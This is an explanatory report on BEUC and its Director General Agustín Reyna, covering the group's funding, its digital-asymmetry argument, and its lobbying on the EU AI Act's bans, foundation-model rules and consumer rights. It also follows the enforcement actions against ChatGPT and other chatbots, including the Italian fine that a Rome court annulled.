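# Agustín Reyna and BEUC on consumer protection, the EU AI Act and generative AI

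## Agustín Reyna, BEUC and how EU consumer law applies to AI

Agustín Reyna, an Argentine and Belgian lawyer, has been Director General of BEUC since June 2024. BEUC, The European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels umbrella group of more than 40 independent national consumer organisations that lobbies EU institutions on their behalf. One of its larger campaigns concerns artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. BEUC wanted it to protect consumers more directly than it does, and now looks to consumer law to fill the gaps. Reyna speaks for that campaign today, but other people did while the EU was negotiating the Act.

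### Reyna's career and BEUC's voices on AI

Reyna was born in Córdoba in 1985 and studied law at the city's National University. He moved to Belgium in 2009 for an advanced master's in information and communication technology law at the University of Namur, and also holds a doctorate in law from the University of Bremen. He joined BEUC in 2010. According to *Agustín Reyna*, an early profile by the German foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, he led BEUC's Digital Team and covered copyright, data protection, telecommunications and competition.

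Reyna came to specialise in competition. When BEUC announced his appointment as Director General, it credited him with building the practice through which it intervened in the Google Shopping, Android, Amazon and Apple cases. The Google Shopping case lasted 13 years. BEUC complained that Google used its dominance in search to push rival price-comparison services out of sight, and it backed the Commission in court. The EU Court of Justice confirmed the infringement in September 2024. Reyna, previously Director of Legal and Economic Affairs, had taken office as Director General on 15 June 2024, succeeding Monique Goyens, who had led BEUC for almost 17 years.

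Goyens commented for BEUC when the Commission published its AI proposal in April 2021. From 2021 to 2023, Ursula Pachl, Deputy Director General since 2010, usually spoke for BEUC on AI. She oversaw advocacy on digital rights, consumer rights and enforcement and, as BEUC (2024) reported, left at the end of April 2024. The contacts on BEUC's policy papers are other staff, such as David Martin for *AI Rights for Consumers* (2019). Reyna's posts on BEUC's blog, listed on its page *All posts by Agustin Reyna*, dealt with mergers, antitrust and digital markets up to January 2024. His first post there on AI dates from February 2025.

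Reyna may still have contributed to the earlier work. According to a profile from his years as director, on the website of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS's *Agustin Reyna*), he headed a department of five teams, including Digital, and personally led Financial Services and coordinated competition enforcement. It is hard to tell from public documents how much he shaped BEUC's AI policy in that role.

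### What BEUC is and who pays for it

Consumer groups from six countries founded BEUC in 1962. According to BEUC's *Who we are*, it now has 42 members in 31 countries, including non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and a secretariat of more than 50 people. Full members pay BEUC 0.45% of their income.

Those fees made up 27.6% of BEUC's €6.8 million income in 2024, according to its *Financial Information*. Another 35.2% came from an EU operating grant, 29.9% from foundation-funded projects and 4.5% from EU-funded projects. BEUC refuses corporate money, but about 40% of its income comes from the EU institutions it lobbies, and its policy papers carry a notice of EU co-funding.

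The European Commission discloses the subsidy in *European and international consumer organisations*, which names BEUC as one of two federations that receive one and describes influencing EU policy as part of such federations' purpose. A critic can fairly say that a lobby has reason to soften its criticism when its largest funder is also its main audience. BEUC still criticised the Commission's AI proposal in a press release titled *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), which carried the grant notice.

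Much of BEUC's lobbying is routine contact. Its *Annual report 2024* lists 169 meetings with Commission staff that year, eight with directors-general or their deputies and one with a Commissioner. BEUC also supplies evidence, often from tests and surveys by its members, intervenes in court cases, and files complaints with regulators, including the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, through which national consumer authorities act together across borders. From 2022 to 2024 it worked on AI with ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting, to stop standards bodies from deciding questions of fundamental rights that both groups thought lawmakers should decide. According to the annual report, the Commission's 2024 review of digital consumer law refers to BEUC's work more than 30 times. These references are good evidence that officials read the work, though weaker evidence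 that it changed their minds.

### The AI Act and the older laws

The AI Act regulates AI systems in tiers. The top tier covers practices prohibited by Article 5, such as social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly because of the rating. The next tier covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU law already subjects to an outside safety check, as with many medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the legal requirements. For many listed uses, makers do this assessment themselves. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as a chatbot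 provider's duty to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Other AI systems face almost no new duties. The Act has separate rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models and which developers can build into many different services.

Much of what consumers buy falls into the lower risk tiers. In 2021 BEUC gave smart thermostats as an example, and Reyna made the same general point to Euronews (2024) soon after taking office.

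A product that escapes the Act's main duties must still comply with older law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead or pressure consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made, whether through a salesman or an algorithm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for using personal data, and its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Product safety law bans dangerous goods from the market, and product liability law entitles people injured by defective ones to compensation. BEUC (2020) considered these laws insufficient. It said the duties to tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the result were very limited in scope, and that authorities lacked effective tools for oversight.

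Several of these laws can apply to the same conduct. In his lecture slides *Challenges in Digital Markets*, Reyna used Facebook's handling of user data as the example. The Belgian data protection authority found that Facebook had no valid consent for tracking people outside its own site. Italy's consumer authority treated the way Facebook obtained consent as an aggressive commercial practice, and in 2019 the German competition authority found that the company had abused its dominant position. Reyna left open which authority should go first and whether one remedy could deal with several kinds of harm.

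His fullest early piece on algorithms in consumer markets is *The Price Is (Not) Right* (2019), an article for the events company Informa Connect. It concerns personalised pricing, where a seller sets each customer's price from data about that customer. Economists have a respectable defence of the practice, which an invented example illustrates. Suppose three people would pay at most €100, €70 and €30 for something that costs €20 to supply. A seller who must charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at €70. Two people buy, the seller makes €100, and the keenest buyer pays €30 less than her limit, so the total gain is €130. If the seller knows each person's limit and charges it, all three buy and the total gain rises to €140, but the seller takes all of it.

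Reyna answered first that EU competition law protects consumers' share of the gain, not the total, a point he took from a Commission paper. He also argued that the limits are not fixed, because a seller can raise them with a "last minute" pop-up or a message that three other people are looking at the same offer. He doubted that poorer customers would get the discounts, since richer ones may be better informed and better at avoiding the practice. He acknowledged that the effects needed more research.

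In the legal part of the article, Reyna found no outright ban on personalised pricing. He thought Article 22 of the GDPR would usually require the customer's explicit consent, but consumer law did not even require sellers to disclose that a price was personalised. EU law has required this disclosure since May 2022. However, BEUC's *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2022) cites an experiment for the OECD in which such notices had no significant effect on what people bought, even though participants on average thought personalised pricing was unfair.

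### Digital asymmetry

Much of consumer law consists of giving people information, so it has a problem if information does not protect them. BEUC attributes this failure to what it calls digital asymmetry, a lasting imbalance of knowledge and power between consumers and the firms that design digital services. The idea comes from a study by six academics in law, philosophy and communication science, which BEUC commissioned with money from the Adessium Foundation. One of the academics, Natali Helberger, had already written with Reyna on how consumer law and data protection law fit together.

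*EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021) begins with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's model of the consumer. Courts normally ask how a practice would affect the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The exception is the vulnerable consumer, a member of an identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them easier to exploit. This approach treats vulnerability as a trait that only a minority of people have.

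The study rejects that picture for digital markets. A shop has the same layout for everyone who walks in, but an app can record how each user behaves, show different versions to different people, keep whichever sells best and then adjust it to the individual. Over time, the process reveals the moods and habits that make a given person give in, even if that person is not old, ill or gullible. The longer someone uses a service, the more its owner knows about them and the harder it is to leave. In the study's example, users trust a fitness app with intimate data so that it can help them, and the app's owner can use both the trust and the data to sell to them.

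Much of the study's argument relies on a distinction from philosophy. A person is *dispositionally* vulnerable when something could be used against them, and *occurrently* vulnerable when it is actually affecting them. A firm that holds a profile of which sales techniques work on a customer has made that customer dispositionally vulnerable, even if it never uses the profile. The study therefore concludes that "most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable" online.

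The study reports objections from scholars who think this stretches the word too far. Norbert Reich wanted to distinguish vulnerability from the ordinary weakness of any buyer facing a seller. Alyson Cole objects that universal theories of vulnerability hide the groups who need help most, because the label fits everyone. The study's reply is that people differ in how easily potential vulnerability becomes actual, so the law should look at what causes the change. This answers Cole better than Reich. The conclusion relies heavily on the word "potentially", and an account of what firms are able to do doesn't show how often they do it or how much consumers lose. The argument doesn't need those figures to justify examining the design of a service as well as the wording of its advertisements, but it needs more support to justify presuming that a firm has broken the law.

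In its 2022 paper, BEUC divides digital asymmetry into control over the design of the service, the consumer's weak bargaining position (accept the terms or leave) and unequal knowledge. It says that asymmetry is not in itself an unfair practice. Asymmetry also puts regulators at a disadvantage, which makes enforcement difficult. They cannot see from outside how a system works, and the system may change while they investigate. BEUC had experienced this with its own data protection complaint against Google, when the interfaces at issue changed during the investigation.

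BEUC therefore proposes reversing the burden of proof. In legal proceedings, a trader would have to produce conclusive evidence of how its practice works. If it failed to, the law would presume that the practice exploits digital asymmetry to distort consumers' choices. The 2005 directive already contains a similar rule, which lets authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as false if none is provided. One objection is that firms would have to prove a negative. This only partly applies to a trader's own practice, because the trader's main duty is to disclose how the practice works, and the authority still has to judge what is disclosed. The objection is stronger against a further clause, under which the operator of an online marketplace could have to prove that asymmetry "is not used" to distort choice, because every interface influences choices somehow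 and BEUC does not say how much influence would be too much.

Reyna raised a related idea in his own name two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In his slides for the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive* (2021), he suggested that lawmakers consider reversing the burden of proof for people harmed by defective products, including AI-powered goods. This would benefit injured people seeking compensation, not regulators.

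### The 2020 survey

Those slides also quote a BEUC survey on AI, which Goyens had presented in September 2020 and which BEUC cited again when the AI Act proposal appeared. Consumer groups in nine EU countries ran the survey in November and December 2019. According to the full report, BEUC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a market research company put 22 questions online to panels of just over 1,000 people each in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 each in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. In the first four countries, the questionnaire also went out by post. The company selected respondents by age, gender and region, and the results were weighted to match national populations.

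In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that companies are using AI to manipulate consumer decisions, compared with 52% in the other five countries. BEUC reports the two groups separately because respondents in the five could answer "no opinion" to such questions, while postal respondents in the four could not. The gap is therefore not good evidence of a north–south divide. Large majorities in both groups (77% and 66%) wanted a right to refuse automated decisions. Respondents still saw uses for AI, and 91% thought it useful for predicting traffic accidents.

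The manipulation figures measure respondents' opinions rather than actual manipulation, which respondents were poorly placed to observe. Some 43% called themselves ill-informed about AI or had never heard of it, and only 18% reported having encountered product recommendations, the most familiar automated service in the survey. BEUC's own account of digital asymmetry implies that a consumer whom a firm had successfully manipulated would be especially unlikely to realise it. The answers also date from three years before ChatGPT, so they do not cover generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, which is what most people now think of when they hear "AI".

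## What BEUC wanted the AI Act to ban and regulate

BEUC set out its demands for the AI Act in *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021), a position paper published six months after the Commission's proposal. BEUC welcomed the idea of an AI law, including outright bans on some practices, but thought the Commission had left out most of the AI that consumers encounter. It wanted rules for AI outside the high-risk tier and a stricter list of prohibited practices. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it also pressed for rules on the models behind such products.

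### Rules beyond the high-risk tier

The Commission defined AI broadly but put almost all of the law's duties on high-risk systems. The law's first recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose and guides courts in interpreting it) also stopped member states from restricting AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". BEUC thought this combination was dangerous. The Act had almost no rules for AI-powered toys, smart meters or the algorithms that select social media posts, and a country that wanted such rules might have no power to write its own.

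The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), keeps that sentence but limits its effect. National laws that serve other public interests, such as protecting minors, still apply if they are not specific to AI. Countries may also adopt AI rules that are more favourable to workers. The act has no such clause for consumers, so BEUC's concern still applies to national laws specifically about consumer AI.

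BEUC's main remedy was binding principles for every AI system, including transparency, accountability, fairness, non-discrimination and safety, with more duties for riskier systems. It argued that a system's risk class does not matter to someone it has harmed. That is true after the harm, but lawmakers have to decide in advance where checks are worth the burden. The principles were also vague. For example, BEUC wanted all AI to be fair to individuals and society but did not explain how the developer of a playlist generator could show that it was fair.

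The European Parliament adopted a mild version in June 2023. Article 4a of its amendments would have required companies to make "their best efforts" to follow general principles. The final Act includes similar principles only as non-binding guidance in a recital, and developers of lower-risk AI can choose whether to sign codes of conduct.

BEUC also wanted more uses on the high-risk list, including AI that sets insurance premiums. The final list, in Annex III, covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. BEUC also objected that the Commission could later add uses only within the areas Annex III already named, and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act still has both limits. A new use of AI that only costs consumers money would therefore be hard to add, although recital 48 counts consumer protection among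 the relevant rights, which gives the Commission some room to do so.

BEUC wanted an outside body to carry out every conformity assessment of a high-risk system. It saw a conflict of interest in letting a company that is in a hurry to sell a product judge whether that product is legal. The EU did not require outside assessment for most Annex III systems. BEUC made a good point about incentives, but it did not discuss what outside checks would cost or whether there were enough qualified assessors. The same paper also relied on self-assessment elsewhere, proposing that every provider classify its own system as high, medium or low risk and check it against the list of bans.

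### The bans, as proposed and as adopted

Article 5 of the Commission's proposal listed four prohibited practices. BEUC asked the EU to widen all four and add two more.

| Practice | Commission's proposal, 2021 | BEUC's demand, 2021 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | "Subliminal techniques" used "in order to" distort behaviour, with physical or psychological harm | No subliminal test, no proof of intent; economic and societal harm count | Subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and significant harm |
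| Exploiting vulnerability | Vulnerability due to age or disability | Also temporary states such as grief, and vulnerability that profiling creates | Vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" |
| Social scoring | By or for public authorities, if it leads to certain kinds of bad treatment | By anyone, in any context | By anyone, if it leads to certain kinds of bad treatment |
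| Remote biometric identification in public spaces | Real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions | Also all use by private bodies, without exceptions | Real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban, except for limited health and research uses | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Scientifically unproven AI | No ban | Ban | No general ban |

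The manipulation ban changed most. BEUC had three objections to the Commission's version. First, a ban limited to subliminal techniques excludes anyone who suspects manipulation, even though firms can openly frustrate or anger people into a choice. Second, the words "in order to" would require an authority to prove a firm's intent, which outsiders can rarely do and which EU law on unfair commercial practices does not require. Third, a ban limited to harm to health would miss cases where consumers only lose money.

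BEUC's first example of economic harm was insurers that raise prices for customers who seem unlikely to switch. A ban on distorting behaviour might miss this practice even if economic harm counted, because the insurer profits from the customers' inertia but does not cause it. BEUC gave a better example in a footnote, which described manipulated interfaces that pushed people into larger political donations than they had planned.

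The adopted wording covers the effect of manipulation as well as its aim. This change came before the final negotiations, since it already appears in the draft in *AI Act*, an April 2023 chart by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to Parliament's amendments. BEUC did not get intent removed entirely, because a technique that is not subliminal must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. However, under recital 29 an authority need not show that the firm intended the harm.

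Economic harm now counts too, as the same recital mentions damage to "financial interests". But the harm must be significant, a threshold that was not in the Commission's proposal. Suppose a shopping app manipulates a million people into each spending an extra €20 a year. The app takes in an extra €20 million, but nobody loses much. Article 5 protects groups as well as individuals, and recital 29 includes harm that builds up over time, so an authority could argue that the total loss should count. Neither provision settles whether small losses to many people add up to significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold and may be the easier law to use.

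Other critics thought the ban went too far. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that it rested on unfounded fears of mind control, duplicated existing safeguards and would hold back legitimate uses of AI. The duplication argument has some merit for consumer sales, where the 2005 directive already applies, but that directive does not protect people outside their dealings with traders. Lawmakers addressed the concern about legitimate uses in recital 29, which states that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

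BEUC argued that grief or emotional distress can make anyone temporarily easy to exploit, and that digital asymmetry makes all consumers vulnerable to some degree. It complained that the proposal would allow an AI system to exploit someone's gambling addiction to their financial loss. The final Act extends protection from such exploitation to people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, but not to people in temporary emotional states. A gambling addict might qualify if a court treated the addiction as a disability, but a recently widowed customer would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban instead.

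BEUC opposed social scoring by companies because it can lead to discrimination and because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Its example was a system patented by Airbnb that could rate people's trustworthiness from their social media and other online data. The adopted ban applies to companies, but only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A rental platform could break the ban by turning guests away over unrelated social media posts, but probably not by turning them away for damaging their last rental. BEUC wanted no such conditions, but its proposed ban on AI that judges trustworthiness from behaviour or personal attributes, read literally, could also have outlawed fraud checks and credit scores.

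Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by scanning the faces of passers-by. BEUC considered it too intrusive for any private body to use in public spaces. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that Parliament voted in June 2023 to prohibit real-time identification in such places, which went a long way towards BEUC's position. The final ban covers only law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces is instead subject to the GDPR, which forbids the processing of biometric data with limited exceptions. According to Recital 39 of the AI Act, data protection authorities have already used the GDPR to prohibit remote identification.

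BEUC opposed emotion recognition partly on scientific grounds. It quoted researchers who concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. It also feared that companies would read customers' faces in real time and change what those customers saw or were offered. Recital 44 of the final Act expresses similar doubts about the science, but Article 5 bans the technology only in workplaces and education. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the imbalance of power in those settings. BEUC sees a similar imbalance between companies and consumers, although customers can usually leave a shop more easily than employees can leave a job.

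The last proposed ban was the least developed. It would have covered AI whose scientific validity is unproven or whose claimed benefits have been scientifically debunked. BEUC worried about fraud, and gave the example of software marketed as able to detect a person's character or sexual orientation from their face. It did not say how much evidence a product would need or who would judge that evidence, and almost any new product lacks studies at first. Lawmakers left this ban out, but Article 5 now covers part of BEUC's example. It prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation, race, political opinions or religious beliefs, whether or not the systems work.

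BEUC also wanted companies to have to prove that they had not broken any of these bans, which the Act does not require. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The AI Omnibus has since added two more bans, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records.

### The high-risk filter

By autumn 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the law's final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. On 2 October, Ursula Pachl and a colleague wrote to policymakers with BEUC's priorities. Their letter, BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), began with who decides whether a system is high-risk.

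The Commission's proposal automatically classified any system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Parliament and the Council wanted to add an exemption for those that posed little danger. BEUC and more than 100 other civil society organisations objected that developers would then decide for themselves whether the law's main duties applied to them. Careless developers could avoid the cost of compliance and undercut careful ones, and authorities would struggle to enforce the law.

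The case for some filter was reasonable. Annex III covers broad areas such as recruitment, and a program that only finds duplicate job applications has little influence over who gets hired. The final Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already done, looks for patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. The developer must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documentation to authorities that ask for it.

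The filter never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. Software that scores a person's credit or prices their health insurance will normally involve profiling and so remain high-risk. BEUC's objection is stronger for other listed uses, where the developer still makes the first judgement and an authority may never ask to see the reasoning. BEUC's own 2021 plan for self-classification had the same weakness, although it was meant to bring more systems under the rules rather than take some out, as the filter does.

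### Foundation models

Foundation models were harder to fit into the Act because its risk tiers depend largely on what a system is for. A model that can write poems, answer medical questions and help to assess loan applications has no single purpose. BEUC had raised this problem in 2021, warning that companies were selling general-purpose AI for buyers to develop further, and that the AI's "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" might not cover what buyers did with it.

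Parliament proposed Article 28b, which would have put duties on the developer of every foundation model, whatever the developer's size or the model's eventual use. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their training data, and test and register their models. Generative AI would have carried extra duties, including safeguards against illegal content and a summary of copyrighted training material. BEUC backed this approach and warned that the Act would hardly regulate ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika if the rules covered only high-risk uses.

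In October, negotiators discussed a tiered compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable models and the most widely used systems. BEUC responded with *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), a press release issued the day before a trilogue meeting. BEUC called the approach unclear and complex and feared that only the products of very large companies would face adequate rules.

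In a joint paper in November, France, Germany and Italy then proposed a weaker approach, "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. European developers such as France's Mistral AI also wanted the law to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. On this view, a recipe app and a hiring tool built on the same model need different rules, and duties on the model itself would burden small European companies trying to catch up with richer American ones.

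BEUC had already answered part of this in October, when it argued that it does not matter to consumers whether a small or a large company harms them, and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently. That is a good reason not to exempt small companies, but it doesn't show that they can afford the same paperwork as Google. BEUC's chatbot examples are a better answer to the claim that only applications need rules. Millions of people use ChatGPT directly, for purposes that Annex III does not list. And a company that builds on someone else's model often cannot inspect the training data or correct the model's faults, so rules for applications alone would give it duties that only the model's developer could fulfil.

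BEUC's case rested mainly on harm to consumers: manipulation, convincing falsehoods, privacy violations, fraud and bias. It was also political, as BEUC mentioned disinformation and Pachl warned that without proper rules big companies would shape society in place of democratic institutions. Neither the October letter nor the press release discusses the dangers often associated with the most powerful models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. This partly explains BEUC's dislike of tiers. Concentrating on the most capable models makes more sense for preventing catastrophic misuse than for preventing fraud, because a fraudster can do plenty of damage with a mediocre model.

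The final Act largely follows the tiered plan, with binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety testing and incident reporting. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold depends on the model rather than the company's size, so a small company could face the strictest rules, but most chatbots from small companies fall below it.

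### BEUC's verdict on the deal

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and BEUC criticised it the same day in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). Pachl called the consumer protections "underwhelming" and said the deal relied too much on companies' goodwill. But she welcomed the ban on social scoring, the high-risk status of AI in insurance, and new rights to complain and to seek collective redress. The legal text was not yet final when she commented, and some of her points fit the adopted Act better than others.

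Her praise was a little too generous. The social scoring ban still has the conditions BEUC had wanted to remove, and life and health insurance are the only types of insurance that count as high-risk. Some of BEUC's criticism was too harsh. It said that emotion recognition would "still be allowed", which is true in shops and apps but not in workplaces or schools. Annex III also lists emotion recognition as high-risk where it remains legal, which was the fallback BEUC had asked for in October.

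BEUC was right that developers of foundation models would not have to submit to independent audits. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate models itself and bring in outside experts, but it does not have to examine each model before release.

The complaint about toys and virtual assistants was partly right. AI in a toy is high-risk only if the toy needs an outside check before sale, and many toys don't. An ordinary virtual assistant is usually subject only to the Act's transparency duties. For products like these, Pachl wanted authorities to use product safety law, the GDPR and consumer law as a safety net.

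## Investigations, complaints and compensation when AI harms consumers

BEUC had been asking authorities to use these older laws against chatbots since March 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It also wanted the Act to let consumers complain, demand an explanation and sue as a group, and it wanted liability law to compensate people harmed by AI. Consumers gained several of these rights in law. But a court annulled the best-known fine against a chatbot company, and it is still unclear how consumers can get compensation for some kinds of harm.

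### The campaign of 2023

On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American civil society group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt further commercial releases of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, until OpenAI had safeguards against deception and bias. The same day, in BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), Ursula Pachl urged EU and national authorities to investigate at once, because the AI Act would not take effect for years.

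Meyer (2023), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, quoted the Berlin technology lawyer Niko Härting, who saw "no chance" that EU-level regulators would act against OpenAI while the AI Act was under negotiation. His prediction didn't cover national authorities, which enforce most of the laws BEUC had in mind and could do so without the AI Act.

BEUC then wrote to two networks of national authorities. On 12 April it asked the Consumer Safety Network, which deals with dangerous products, to look at chatbots, and stressed the risks to mental health. On 21 April it wrote to the CPC Network and the European Commission. Foo reports in the Reuters article *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* that BEUC warned that chatbots produce text that seems reliable but is often wrong, which could mislead consumers and result in deceptive advertising.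 It thought children were especially at risk.

National consumer groups joined in on 20 June. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) counts 14 countries. The 14 organisations it lists come from only 13 countries, because two are Greek. The 14th country is France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the action by publishing a warning to consumers. Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* wrongly places all 13 countries in the EU, although Iceland, Norway and North Macedonia are not members. Da Re, a member of the European Parliament, repeated the error in a written question, *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection* (2023).

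### Which law for which harm

The groups timed their calls to coincide with the publication of the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a report to which BEUC contributed. It compares the harms of generative AI with the existing laws that might address them and identifies where those laws fit poorly.

Data protection law was the most promising option. Developers train their models on text from the internet, which includes personal data. The report argued that if OpenAI had no legal ground for using such data in Italy, it had none anywhere in the EU, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in every member state. Chatbots also invent facts about real people, and OpenAI admitted that it might not be able to correct these errors. The report questioned whether general-purpose models could be compatible with the GDPR, because removing Europeans' personal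 data from the training material would be so slow and expensive.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive suits harms connected with selling, such as unlabelled advertisements in a chatbot's answers or false information from a shopping assistant. It fits less well when a companion chatbot simulates romantic feelings to keep someone talking, because the directive protects consumers' "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Commission guidance suggests that continuing to scroll can count as such a decision, but the guidance does not bind courts.

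The product safety directive in force in 2023 mentioned neither software nor mental health, so BEUC's letter to the safety authorities relied on an uncertain reading of it. Its replacement, the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024 and covers both. BEUC would have a stronger case if it sent the same letter today.

### What authorities did

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. BEUC made its first call the same day, so it is unlikely to have prompted the ban. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later heard the case, the authority acted after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March.

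On 11 April the Garante conditionally suspended the ban, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a privacy notice, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The Norwegian Consumer Council called these "quick fixes" and doubted that people could use the new rights in practice.

The authority continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had begun training its models without first identifying a legal ground, had informed people poorly, had not checked users' ages, and had not notified the authority of the breach. It also penalised OpenAI for not running a public information campaign that the authority had ordered in 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign. ThePrint reported OpenAI's objection that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period.

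On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority confirmed that it recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

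The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it sent Ireland only the evidence on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate. Under that opinion, any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, and that this question now presumably falls to Ireland.

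The one-stop shop spares companies parallel cases in many countries, and consumers can also benefit from consistent decisions. But in this case it left consumers without a decision on the merits three years after the first order.

The European response was weaker still. The Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023, but its May 2024 report offered only "preliminary views". According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. Härting was therefore largely right about the EU level.

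Enforcement can be judged by what companies change as well as by fines, and the same commentary credits regulators with real changes. OpenAI made some within weeks of the Italian ban. Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause, for almost a year, its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train the chatbot Grok.

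Authorities have kept opening cases since. In early 2025 Italy restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into sexualised images that people had made of others with Grok. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported in July 2026 that the Italian authority had imposed a €158,000 fine on the maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, partly over its safeguards for minors.

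All these cases rest on data protection law, but BEUC had asked for more than data protection enforcement. Manipulation and dangerous advice are mainly matters for consumer and safety authorities. When BEUC repeated its appeal in October 2023, the consumer protection investigation it mentioned was the US Federal Trade Commission's, into OpenAI's data collection and ChatGPT's false statements.

### Rights for individuals in the AI Act

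The Commission's 2021 proposal gave consumers almost no rights of their own. Parliament added several, and in an October 2023 letter BEUC asked negotiators to keep five: to complain to an authority, to know that a high-risk system is in use, to get an explanation of its decisions, to seek collective redress, and to take an authority to court if it fails to act. The final Act contains versions of the first four. It has no special right to sue an authority, so consumers whose complaints are not acted on must rely on national law.

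Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products and AI systems on sale. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the person has no right under the Act to a decision. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR, where a data protection authority must handle a complaint and report on the outcome, and the person can take it to court if it fails to do so.

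Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body makes a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The system must have a use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

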